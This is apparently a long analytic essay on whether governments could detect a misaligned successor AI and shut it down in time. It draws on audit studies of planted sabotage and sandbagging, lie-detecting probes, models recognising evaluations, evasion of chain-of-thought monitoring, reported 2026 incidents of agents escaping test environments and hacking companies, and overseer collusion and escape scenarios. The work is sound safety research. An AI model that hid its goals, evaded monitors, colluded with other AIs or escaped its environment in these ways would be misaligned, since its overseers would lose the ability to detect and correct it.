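People detect misalignment sooner if they test the AI often, with tools it didn't design, and if someone is responsible for following up odd results. Detection takes longer if the AI is hiding its misalignment, or if its ordinary work produces so many harmless oddities that people mistake a real warning for another one. The governments agree sooner if they decided in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown, and later if they would lose a lot from one. They also need more time to act the further the AI has spread.

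The time left to act after misalignment is found depends on how quickly the AI gains resources and authority. It can also change once people start to respond, because an AI that learns it is under suspicion may hurry. That might help people if the AI attacks before it is ready, but it might just leave them less time. In a treacherous turn, the first sign may be the attack itself, which would leave almost no time to act.

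*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. It is too late to act only once regaining control is impossible, but governments may hesitate long before then. Shutting down an AI that runs a few laboratories would disrupt little, but shutting down one that runs the power grid could kill people. So governments will probably take longer to agree to a shutdown as the time left to act runs out.

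### What audits find

An alignment audit is a search for goals or behaviour that an AI's developers did not intend. Researchers test audits by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether someone else can find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which deliberately scored below their ability on some tests.

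Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, into readable sentences. The paper's auditors had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe.

| Audit | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chatting with the model | Found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
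| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chatting, plus the best extra tool | Found it in 58.0% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated auditor alone | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated auditor and a human | Exposed all 3 and flagged neither harmless model |
| Taylor and colleagues | 160 person-hours, without retraining the models | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
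| Taylor and colleagues | A further 80 person-hours, with retraining | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Anthropic | Other interpretability tools | Found the motive less than 3% of the time |
| Anthropic | The new tool | Found it 12–15% of the time |

The only perfect score came against saboteurs that nobody had trained to hide. The human auditor finished within two hours, working from about 2,100 transcripts that the automated auditor had generated. For two of the saboteurs, the automated auditor had recorded clear examples of sabotage, and even statements of intent, but left them out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. An official who read only the summary would have approved both. The first sign of misalignment can therefore be recorded, and the period for acting on it can begin, without anyone knowing.

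The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' exercise did worse than chance at first, missing one of the two underperforming models and accusing all three harmless ones. Both errors would matter in a settlement, and governments that had heard several false accusations of misalignment would be slower to believe a true one.

Retraining was better at fixing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Retraining also requires someone who knows a correct answer, and there may be no such person for the hardest problems a superintelligence could solve.

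The results in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model and how well they had trained the model not to confess. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. It helped only modestly on models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, cut the auditor's overall success rate to 22.3%. Tools that found useful evidence in separate tests often failed to help the auditor, which overlooked the evidence, could not tell it from noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

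These scores may understate what a determined government could do, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and each run was short. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier auditing agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But the scoring in these runs was generous, since one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. Two governments can't shut down the AI that keeps the peace between them based on ten suspicions, most of which are probably false.

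### Detecting lies from activations

The most encouraging result comes from probes, small programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. They then took two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one was lying. Nobody could have told the denials apart by reading them. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

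If those rates held for a successor AI, the governments could learn a lot from a single interview. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the AI is misaligned, and they ask it whether it has undisclosed goals. A flagged denial would raise the chance to 89%, because 0.2 × 0.94 is much larger than 0.8 × 0.03. An unflagged denial would lower it to about 1.5%.

There is reason to doubt that the rates would hold. The models were far from superintelligent, and researchers had planted their goals. The probes are designed to detect falsehoods, not statements that are misleading but true. They also can't reveal a harmful goal that the AI has not yet formed, like the electrode plan in Bostrom's example.

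Volume is also a problem. An AI that ran much of two economies might make a million statements a day. A 3% error rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms a day, and people would have to search for the real lies among them. Unless their error rate falls substantially, such probes are therefore better suited to formal interviews than to constant surveillance.

However, the probes improved as the models got larger. They also did slightly better than AI monitors that read a record of the agent's actions. In simulated office work with hidden side tasks, the best probe scored a harmful step higher than a harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best such monitor. The probes also used far less compute. So a wider capability gap does not necessarily make every kind of detection harder, at least over the range tested so far. Humans would still need access to the successor's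 activations through equipment that the successor could not alter.

### Evidence of concealment

An audit is informative only if the AI behaves during it as it would elsewhere. Anthropic warns that a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, and cites work including *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

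Models often seem to recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic applied its activation-reading tool to a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, the tool found signs that Claude suspected a test, though Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a widely used set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. These figures are estimates because the tool sometimes produces made-up details, but the gap between tests and real use is large. A model could therefore, in principle, behave well mainly when it thinks people are checking.

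Many developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI cautions that this comparison rests largely on such adversarial tests. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and less likely to break safety rules.

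One of OpenAI's figures is hard to interpret for this reason. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra may have behaved better, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to detect. OpenAI's other tests support the explanation that it behaved better. With a successor AI, though, two governments would see warnings fall whether it was becoming safer or more careful to avoid detection, and they would need evidence from its activations to tell which.

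### How long discovery took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long misbehaviour by AI agents went undiscovered. In the best known, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* covers that attack and a later escape, but its account of the later escape relies on a lawsuit that no court has yet ruled on. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a secondary account, describes a more recent case in which agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

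| Incident | Act | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The government learned of it on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after related actions from 9 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's detailed account on 26 August |
| Escape during an OpenAI training run | 20 September | Allegedly within minutes | By 25 September |
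| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | By 16 November | 16 November |

The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. We can't tell from the dates how much of that time was spent discovering the incident and how much was spent deciding whom to tell, but the difference would not matter to a government that needed to act.

Hugging Face knew about the attack on it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI learned this a week after the attack ended and eleven days after the earliest actions that investigators recovered. A settlement could have the same problem, because a government might notice strange events in its power grid well before anyone linked them to the successor AI.

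OpenAI had tightened its security by the time of the September escape. According to California's complaint, the company detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the complaint is accurate, detection had become very fast, but OpenAI took much longer to act, even though it alone controlled the computers and needed nobody's permission.

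Public cases may also be a poor sample. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by agents from both companies, so the problem is not confined to one developer. Even a complete list of known incidents would make discovery look quicker than it is, because it would leave out any that nobody has discovered yet.

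All of these agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, and they weren't hiding from everyone. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and they believe the agent was looking for the answers to its test. The agent's developer still controlled the computers it ran on. A misaligned successor would have a reason to hide from everyone for years, and it might control the records investigators would need.

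Detection could be faster than it was in 2026. The companies involved then were running routine tests and training, whereas two governments about to hand over their infrastructure would probably watch much more closely. But it would be optimistic to plan on detecting a hidden superintelligence faster than people detected agents that left thousands of traces.

### How long would it take to agree?

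Governments have done little to prepare for making decisions quickly. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommend shared detection criteria, escalation protocols and regular exercises. They also warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, by which point W has already run out.

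*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, also by RAND, in which people had to decide how to respond without knowing what had attacked them. Over two months from spring 2025, RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, with four groups of current and former officials and policy analysts. The participants played the president's most senior national security advisers after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

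Before they knew this, participants struggled to choose a response because the best options were incompatible. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare to pre-empt further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks, but the United States couldn't easily get such deep cooperation while mobilising against China.

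The exercise doesn't show how long attribution would take, since the organisers withheld the answer and chose the one-week gap themselves. It is better evidence of what officials want when they don't know who is responsible. They looked for measures that made sense whoever it was, such as isolating suspect datacentres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also asked for secure communications and a back channel to China that the two governments would already have set up and used before any crisis. Officials can agree on such measures sooner because they don't have to wait for attribution.

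The problem would be worse under a settlement, because both governments would rely on the suspected AI to tell them who had broken the rules. A misaligned successor could blame its own actions on the other power. Each government would then have a plausible explanation other than misalignment for the evidence, and would already be inclined to believe it.

Two rival powers would probably also take longer to act than one. The government that finds the evidence may not want to reveal how it got it, and the other will want its own experts to repeat the tests. If one country depends on the successor more than the other does, it will lose more from a shutdown and will ask for stronger proof.

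Suppose each government has a 70% chance of being convinced within a week, and that they decide independently. If both must consent to a shutdown, the chance that it starts within the week is 49%. If either can order it alone, the chance is 91%. But letting either act alone also makes needless shutdowns more likely. If each government has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the AI is misaligned, the chance of a needless shutdown each year is nearly 10%, compared with 0.25% if both must consent.

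In practice, the two governments' decisions would not be independent. Strong evidence would tend to convince both, while one government's alarm might make the other more suspicious of its motives. A compromise would let either government impose a short pause while both examined the evidence, but require both to agree to anything permanent. Most of the argument would then happen during the pause instead of delaying it, although either government could also use pauses to disrupt the settlement repeatedly.

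Some groundwork for faster decisions exists. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Chatham House says international organisations can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for consensus among states. These protocols might get information to both capitals quickly, but the organisations could not order either government to give up its most important AI.

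### Comparing the delays with the speed of AI

Nobody has observed an AI going from automating AI research to superintelligence, so estimates of how long that would take rest on argument and scenarios. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain going from Agent-4 to the superintelligent Agent-5 in a few months. Christiano estimates years, or possibly months, but for a broader change across the world. The timing is uncertain enough that people might or might not be able to respond in time.

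A delay of the same length matters more when AI is improving faster. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 1.5 over the 84 days of the Medicare delay. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, they would multiply it by about 60 in the same period. A government that acted at the end of those 84 days on evidence from the start would be facing a very different AI.

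These estimates apply most directly to the period before a settlement, when the AIs that will design the successor are still improving. If those AIs are misaligned, the best chance to act may pass before the successor exists, as it does in *AI 2027*. After the handover, the time available to act depends less on how fast AI improves than on how fast the successor gains control of physical things. If the two governments transferred everything in one day, a superintelligent successor might be impossible to stop immediately afterward, and only evidence from before the handover would be useful.

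The worked example below has a slow case with a three-year window and a fast case with a 90-day window, slightly longer than the window in *AI 2027*. Both assume that the governments take 30 days to agree and 14 days to act. These figures are invented, but neither seems too long for rivals who must shut down something they both depend on.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection window | 1,095 days | 90 days |
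| Time to agree and act | 44 days | 44 days |
| Time left for detection | 1,051 days | 46 days |
| Outcome if detection takes 84 days | In time, with 967 days to spare | 38 days too late |
| Outcome if detection takes 11 days | In time, with 1,040 days to spare | In time, with 35 days to spare |

In the slow case, people could take two years to notice the problem and six months to agree, and still act in time. In the fast case, they fail if detection takes as long as the Medicare disclosure did, even if they agree instantly, because 84 days plus 14 is more than 90. They succeed if they detect the problem as quickly as OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack. So if the window is short, agreeing faster can't make up for slow detection.

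Fixed detection times are misleading for an AI that hides well, since each audit might find nothing. Suppose that the governments audit the successor every 30 days and each audit has a 12% chance of finding the misalignment, the lower end of Anthropic's result for its new tool. If the audits are independent, the chance of finding it in time is

1 − 0.88ⁿ

where n is the number of audits that fit into the time left for detection. In the slow case, 35 audits fit, and the chance is 99%. In the fast case only one fits, and the chance is 12%. Weekly audits would fit six into the fast case and raise the chance to 54%.

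Assuming that repeated audits are independent is very generous. An AI that can get past an audit once can probably get past the same audit again, so running it weekly may add little. The governments would do better to use methods that fail for different reasons, such as probes, interviews, human review of transcripts and retraining, and to have separate teams in each country run them without sharing their plans.

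They can also lengthen the window. Handing over authority in stages over three years, with an audit before each stage, could make the slow case more likely, provided the successor did not gain power by other routes in the meantime. This would work only if an audit could delay the next stage. Both governments would find it hard to stop because of one flagged denial if they had already announced the date and dismantled the systems they were replacing.

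## Could reserve AI systems stop the successor?

Even if an audit exposes a misaligned successor in time, the powers still need a way to stop it. People may be too slow and too few to do this alone. They could want help from a reserve AI, but one that is weak enough to trust may not be capable enough to help.

### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though not obviously true, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

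A superintelligence could use what Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), calls superhuman strategies, which are plans that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as a bid for power while the AI was carrying them out. Defenders can't block a plan in advance if they can't foresee it, and they can't catch the AI in the act if they don't recognise what it is doing. Carlsmith therefore expects defenders to need help of superhuman quality.

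Superhuman help against the successor might not have to come from a superintelligent agent. Many weaker AIs working together might provide it, or an AI that is brilliant at one task and poor at the rest, or one that makes predictions without pursuing goals. People can also contribute, as can tools whose properties they can verify themselves. Where defence is much easier than attack, as with the one-time pad, defenders may not need superhuman help.

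If the hypothesis is true, any reserve strong enough to stop the successor could also join it in a takeover, so weakening the reserve enough to make it safe would also leave it unable to help.

The dilemma is less stark if success can be partial, since a reserve that only makes a takeover harder may change what is worth attempting for a misaligned AI. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs around the human level, which might strengthen the world's defences before anyone builds a superintelligence. But he is very sceptical of any plan that has to restrict a full superintelligence without help from trusted AIs that are better than humans.

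### Three kinds of reserve

The powers could store an older system unchanged, keep a system a fixed interval behind the successor, or maintain a rival of equal strength.

| Reserve | What it could do | What it costs | How it weakens the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, stored unchanged | Take over essential services once something else has stopped the successor | Little to store, but chips, power and trained staff to run it | Either government could restart it in secret |
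| System kept a fixed interval behind | Check the successor's work and strengthen defences against it | A permanent development programme and a share of the computing power | AI development continues outside the successor's control |
| Equal rival | Oppose the successor directly | About as much computing power as the successor uses | It recreates the standoff that the settlement was meant to end |

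The stored system is the easiest to reconcile with a settlement. The two governments could encrypt its weights and split the key so that neither could restart it alone, but either could then block its use in an emergency. The stored system would probably lose to a successor that was still running, so it is more useful for replacing the successor than for fighting it.

A reserve system that trails the successor in capability could do more, but somebody would have to keep improving it. The cheapest way would be to use earlier versions of the successor, which would probably have the same flaw. Developing the reserve separately would mean keeping laboratories, researchers and chips, and each government might suspect the other of using them to cheat.

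A rival AI as capable as the successor is the hardest option to justify. Two governments that could live safely with two equal AIs might not need a successor. A rival would also add a danger, because it might be misaligned even if the successor was not.

### How fast the gap grows

If the successor keeps improving, a stored system falls further behind every month. One indication of how quickly this might happen is the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a doubling time of about seven months in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AISI put it at 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

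If task length doubles every D months, a reserve that is L months behind is behind by a factor of

2^(L/D)

For a stored system, L grows with the calendar. For a trailing one it stays the same.

| How far behind the reserve is | Factor, doubling every 4 months | Factor, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 8 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 64 | 11 |
| 5 years | 32,768 | 380 |

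At four months per doubling, a stored system falls behind by a factor of eight in a year, while a system kept four months behind stays behind by a factor of two. Even at the slower rate, a system stored for five years would be far out of date.

These factors do not measure power in a conflict, so an AI that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as likely to win. The tests also leave out much of what would matter in a fight, including weapons, allies, surprise and control of the electricity supply. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue up to superintelligence.

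A fixed interval keeps the factor constant only if progress stays steady. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin said that if all AIs grow exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead widens. He thought the worst case would be a sudden jump, such as discovering nanotechnology, that let whoever made it find all the later improvements first.

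If automated research cut the doubling time from four months to one, a reserve four months behind would trail by a factor of 16. To restore the factor of two, the powers would have to shorten the interval to one month, leaving only a month to test each new reserve before relying on it. They could instead slow the successor down until the reserve caught up, or freeze it so that even a stored system would fall no further behind.

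### Overseeing a stronger AI

A reserve AI weaker than the successor would spend most of its time watching the successor rather than fighting it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games against each other to estimate how well weaker AIs can oversee stronger ones. One model, the Guard, tried to keep control, and another, the Houdini, tried to defeat the Guard.

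The researchers gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was intelligent enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played as well as possible. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

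The estimates below are for a general Elo gap of 400 points, which means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
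| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping over five simulated months | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These figures already assume the best number of steps in a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If skill at a game rises point for point with general rating, and neither role has an advantage, a Guard facing a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time in one step. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the success rate of each step to 24%, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the Guard's role instead has an advantage worth 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain succeeds 58% of the time. A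 chain of reserves is therefore worth building only if oversight already favours the overseer.

In three of the games, extra intelligence helped Guards more than it helped Houdinis. The exception was Backdoor Code, where Houdinis gained more because smarter ones wrote more backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

Applying the results of these games to a superintelligence would be a long extrapolation. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, whereas a misaligned successor would have its own reasons to do so and perhaps years to prepare. Another model narrated the war games and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the games tested whether an escape sounded plausible more than whether it would work. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines don't level off, and there is no obvious way to convert rating points into months of progress. The results do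 show that overseers can fail badly against moderately cleverer opponents, and that the outcome depends heavily on the task.

### When more hardware helps

Whether the powers could make up for a weaker reserve by running more copies of it depends on how much hardware the reserve has compared with all of the successor's, because the successor would run many copies too. A reader of an essay by Carlsmith compares the problem to children, claiming that a team of four-year-olds can always beat a single five-year-old, but that some number of five-year-olds can beat any number of four-year-olds.

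Suppose that a reserve copy does an eighth as much work on some task as a successor copy, and that the work divides perfectly among copies. The reserve then needs eight times the successor's hardware to keep up. If the settlement gives the successor 90% of the computing power and the reserve 10%, the reserve does only 1/72 as much work. Work that requires an idea no reserve copy could come up with can't be divided this way, so no amount of hardware would make up the difference.

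Hardware helps most with checking an AI's actions. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI needs five actions to escape, all of which must go unchecked, and the overseer checks one action in a thousand. An attempt succeeds 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). If the overseer had enough computing power to check nine actions in ten, the success rate would fall to 0.001%.

But the calculation assumes that the overseer recognises every bad action it checks. If it checks everything but has an independent 50% chance of missing each bad action, the AI escapes about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the five actions belong to a plan the overseer cannot understand, it may well miss all of them, and the extra hardware would not help.

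The same example shows why attack can be harder than defence when the attacker needs many steps, any of which could give it away. Attack is easier when any one of many routes would succeed. Carlsmith credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with the example of two equally skilled robbers, one of whom has to guard a painting from the other. The guard may realise that there are too many ways to steal it for him to block them all, and that most look innocent until it is too late.

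If attack is easier than defence, a reserve AI might do better by attacking the successor than by defending people against it. Gatlen points out that a weaker AI could still badly damage a stronger one, for instance by getting a government to bomb its datacentres or by convincing the world to shut both AIs down. The reserve wouldn't need to be as intelligent as the successor, but it would need to persuade people who have the power to act. A successor that knew it was vulnerable would also have a reason to strike first.

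### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin argues that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly at today's level. He says that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

He starts with the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the race ending. Better air might cut the spread of a disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening their immune systems might cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. Machines that continually sequence genetic material from the environment might also detect a silent infection before the AI triggered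 it.

Buterin thinks computer security will eventually favour defenders, because a developer with a superhuman bug-finder can remove the bugs before releasing the code. He concedes that if only an attacker had such a tool, they would find many bugs in the short term. He would counter a super-persuasive AI by giving people their own, slightly weaker AI to warn them of manipulation, starting with the politicians and officials who make the important decisions.

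Buterin sets three conditions for a defence against a dominant AI to work. Local authorities must run much of the world's physical security, using people or AIs that the dominant AI does not control. The dominant AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare. A settlement that put one AI in charge of security, networks and public information could easily break all three conditions. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and he worries that deliberately building a single dominant AI would remove the countermeasures people would need if it proved misaligned.

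In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees with that last worry but doubts that the defences would exist. In the race ending, nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy analyst to hand out. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for defenders to overcome, and would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to set the company back by more than three months. He also points out that even if France's power grid could resist a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

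Tom Davidson, another participant in that discussion, answers that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so six months may not matter much. This is a good point about an AI that has to build an industrial base before it can take over, but it is weaker after a handover, when the successor already runs most of the infrastructure.

Yudkowsky objects that defences rarely arrive before they are needed. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects defences to keep pace with threats on their own. Two governments negotiating a handover could do better by refusing to complete it until the filters, sensors and secure software were in place.

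They would also need to know that the defences worked. Abram Demski notes that by then AI would be producing all the defensive technology, so misaligned AIs working together could leave out the crucial parts or make them badly. Davidson suggests asking an AI for the fifty most promising defences and having human experts write their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it, and people would never agree that the omission was sinister. Comparing the lists might still catch a clumsy saboteur, but not one that exploits dangers no human expert has thought of.

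### Would the reserve change sides?

Holding an AI in reserve doesn't guarantee that it will be on people's side. Carlsmith calls an AI trusted if people can assume it isn't scheming against their safety efforts, and untrusted if they can't. People can trust a model that is too weak to scheme, as he thinks GPT-4 was. They would need some other reason to trust a reserve AI anywhere near as capable as the successor.

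Carlsmith lists several ways to stop an untrusted overseer from colluding with the AI it watches. People can restrict the channels between them, reword messages to destroy hidden signals, and have trusted reviewers check some of the same work. They can also plant fake attacks to see whether the overseer reports them.

Fake attacks are a better test of the overseer than of the successor. A misaligned successor can ignore almost every apparent opportunity and act on only a few. A colluding overseer has less freedom, because reporting even one real attack could ruin the plan. If it can't tell real attacks from fake ones, it has to let the fakes through as well, and people will notice. But a superintelligence might mark the real attacks in a way people could not detect. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted help at that level of capability "extremely dicey".

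Lukas Finnveden expects misaligned AIs to find a way to communicate if they are far smarter than people and widely deployed. He thinks giving different military units different AIs would make collusion harder, but all of those AIs might be misaligned and agree to divide what they gain. Davidson replies that the AIs would have trouble trusting one another, since each would know that the others were willing to lie and break the law, and that a single defector could expose the rest. People would still have to judge whether the defector was telling the truth, and Finnveden thinks they probably couldn't if the AIs were capable enough.

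A misaligned reserve AI might also sincerely oppose the successor to avoid being replaced. Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would willingly build a replacement without being sure it shared Agent-4's goals, and expects Agent-4 to delay the work instead. But if the reserve AI defeated the successor, a misaligned AI would still be in charge.

### Shared faults

A reserve can fail without colluding with the successor if both have the same fault. Suppose that each has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If their faults are independent, the reserve is aligned in 80% of the cases where the successor is misaligned. If they share most of their training, that figure might be only 20%. The reserve's overall chance of being misaligned would still be 20%, but it would mostly be misaligned when the successor was too, which is when people would need it.

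Let s be the chance that a loyal reserve stops a misaligned successor, and q the chance that the reserve shares the fault or joins the successor. Then the chance that the reserve works is

s(1 − q)

Suppose an equal rival has an s of 80% and a q of 70%, while a weaker reserve has an s of 40% and a q of 20%. The equal rival would work 24% of the time and the weaker reserve 32%. These numbers are invented, but they show how independence can matter more than strength.

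A reserve AI that is independent of the successor would be hard to get. Demski observes that even thousands of AI companies would all train with similar methods and data. He adds that an AI can already come to behave like another when its training data includes the other's output. After a few years in power, a successor would have produced much of the world's new writing, software and science, and any reserve trained on that material would learn from the system it was meant to oppose.

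To be reasonably independent, a reserve would need training data from before the successor's influence, or data that people had carefully screened. A separate team would have to train it by a different method, and test it with tools that neither the successor nor its designers had written. It would also need its own chips, power supply and staff, with no connection through which the successor could alter it. None of this would guarantee that the reserve's goals differed from the successor's, because two different methods might still go wrong in the same way.

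The powers should be particularly careful about storing the AIs that designed the successor. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, anyone who restarted Agent-5 to stop Consensus-1 would be relying on one of the two AIs that gave Consensus-1 its goals. The powers would do better to store a system that predates the first AI they had reason to suspect, even though it would be weaker.

Independence also conflicts with keeping the reserve up to date. A stored system from before the handover has had no contact with the successor, but it falls further behind every year. To keep a trailing system close, its developers would be tempted to copy the successor's discoveries, which could carry hidden flaws too subtle for them to find. If they accepted only results they had fully understood and reproduced themselves, the reserve would advance no faster than human understanding, and the gap would still widen.

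## What could physical and network shutdown achieve once the AI has spread?

A misaligned successor might defeat any reserve AI, but it would still need chips and electricity. People can most easily take these away when the AI runs in a few known datacentres and can't quickly move. They can then cut the power and check that everything has stopped.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not cut the power to an escaped AI both quickly and lawfully. Many datacentres also have backup power, which kept some running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six responses, after measures such as revoking the AI's passwords, shutting down the model and ordering the datacentre's operator to act. In their example, a firm builds an agent for commercial hacking,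 and the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending the firm false logs. The developer of the underlying model has no control over the agent, but a power cut might still work because the agent runs on rented machines at a known site.

Two governments preparing a handover could remove most of these obstacles. They could pass the necessary laws in advance, install switches that disconnect the backup generators as well as the grid, and rehearse using them.

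### When the AI runs in many places

Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several datacentres, as Vox points out, and a rogue AI could copy itself to any server it had access to. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, describes an AI that arranges to run on another company's chips. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying for the chips might not know it was there. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run an AI to be smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could train one.

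An escaped AI would still face limits. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* said that advanced chips are scarce and that the internet has no central switch for an AI to seize. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* adds that a site using hundreds of megawatts can't move the way software can, because it needs land, cooling and transformers. Closing the large sites might therefore deprive an escaped AI of most of its computing power, though fragments of it might survive.

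If the settlement has a successor AI run most of the world's AI chips, the AI will be in many countries from the start, with permission, and would not need to escape. The scarcity of chips will then mostly hamper its opponents.

### Three options with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to attack an AI that has spread around the world or soon will. Vermeer assumes that the AI can function without human maintainers. He also assumes that the authorities already know it is an imminent and catastrophic threat, so his analysis leaves out delays in detecting the threat and deciding to act. He chose options that might reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice. This excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a datacentre. He also left out strikes on power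 and computing infrastructure, which he thought would be hard to scale up globally.

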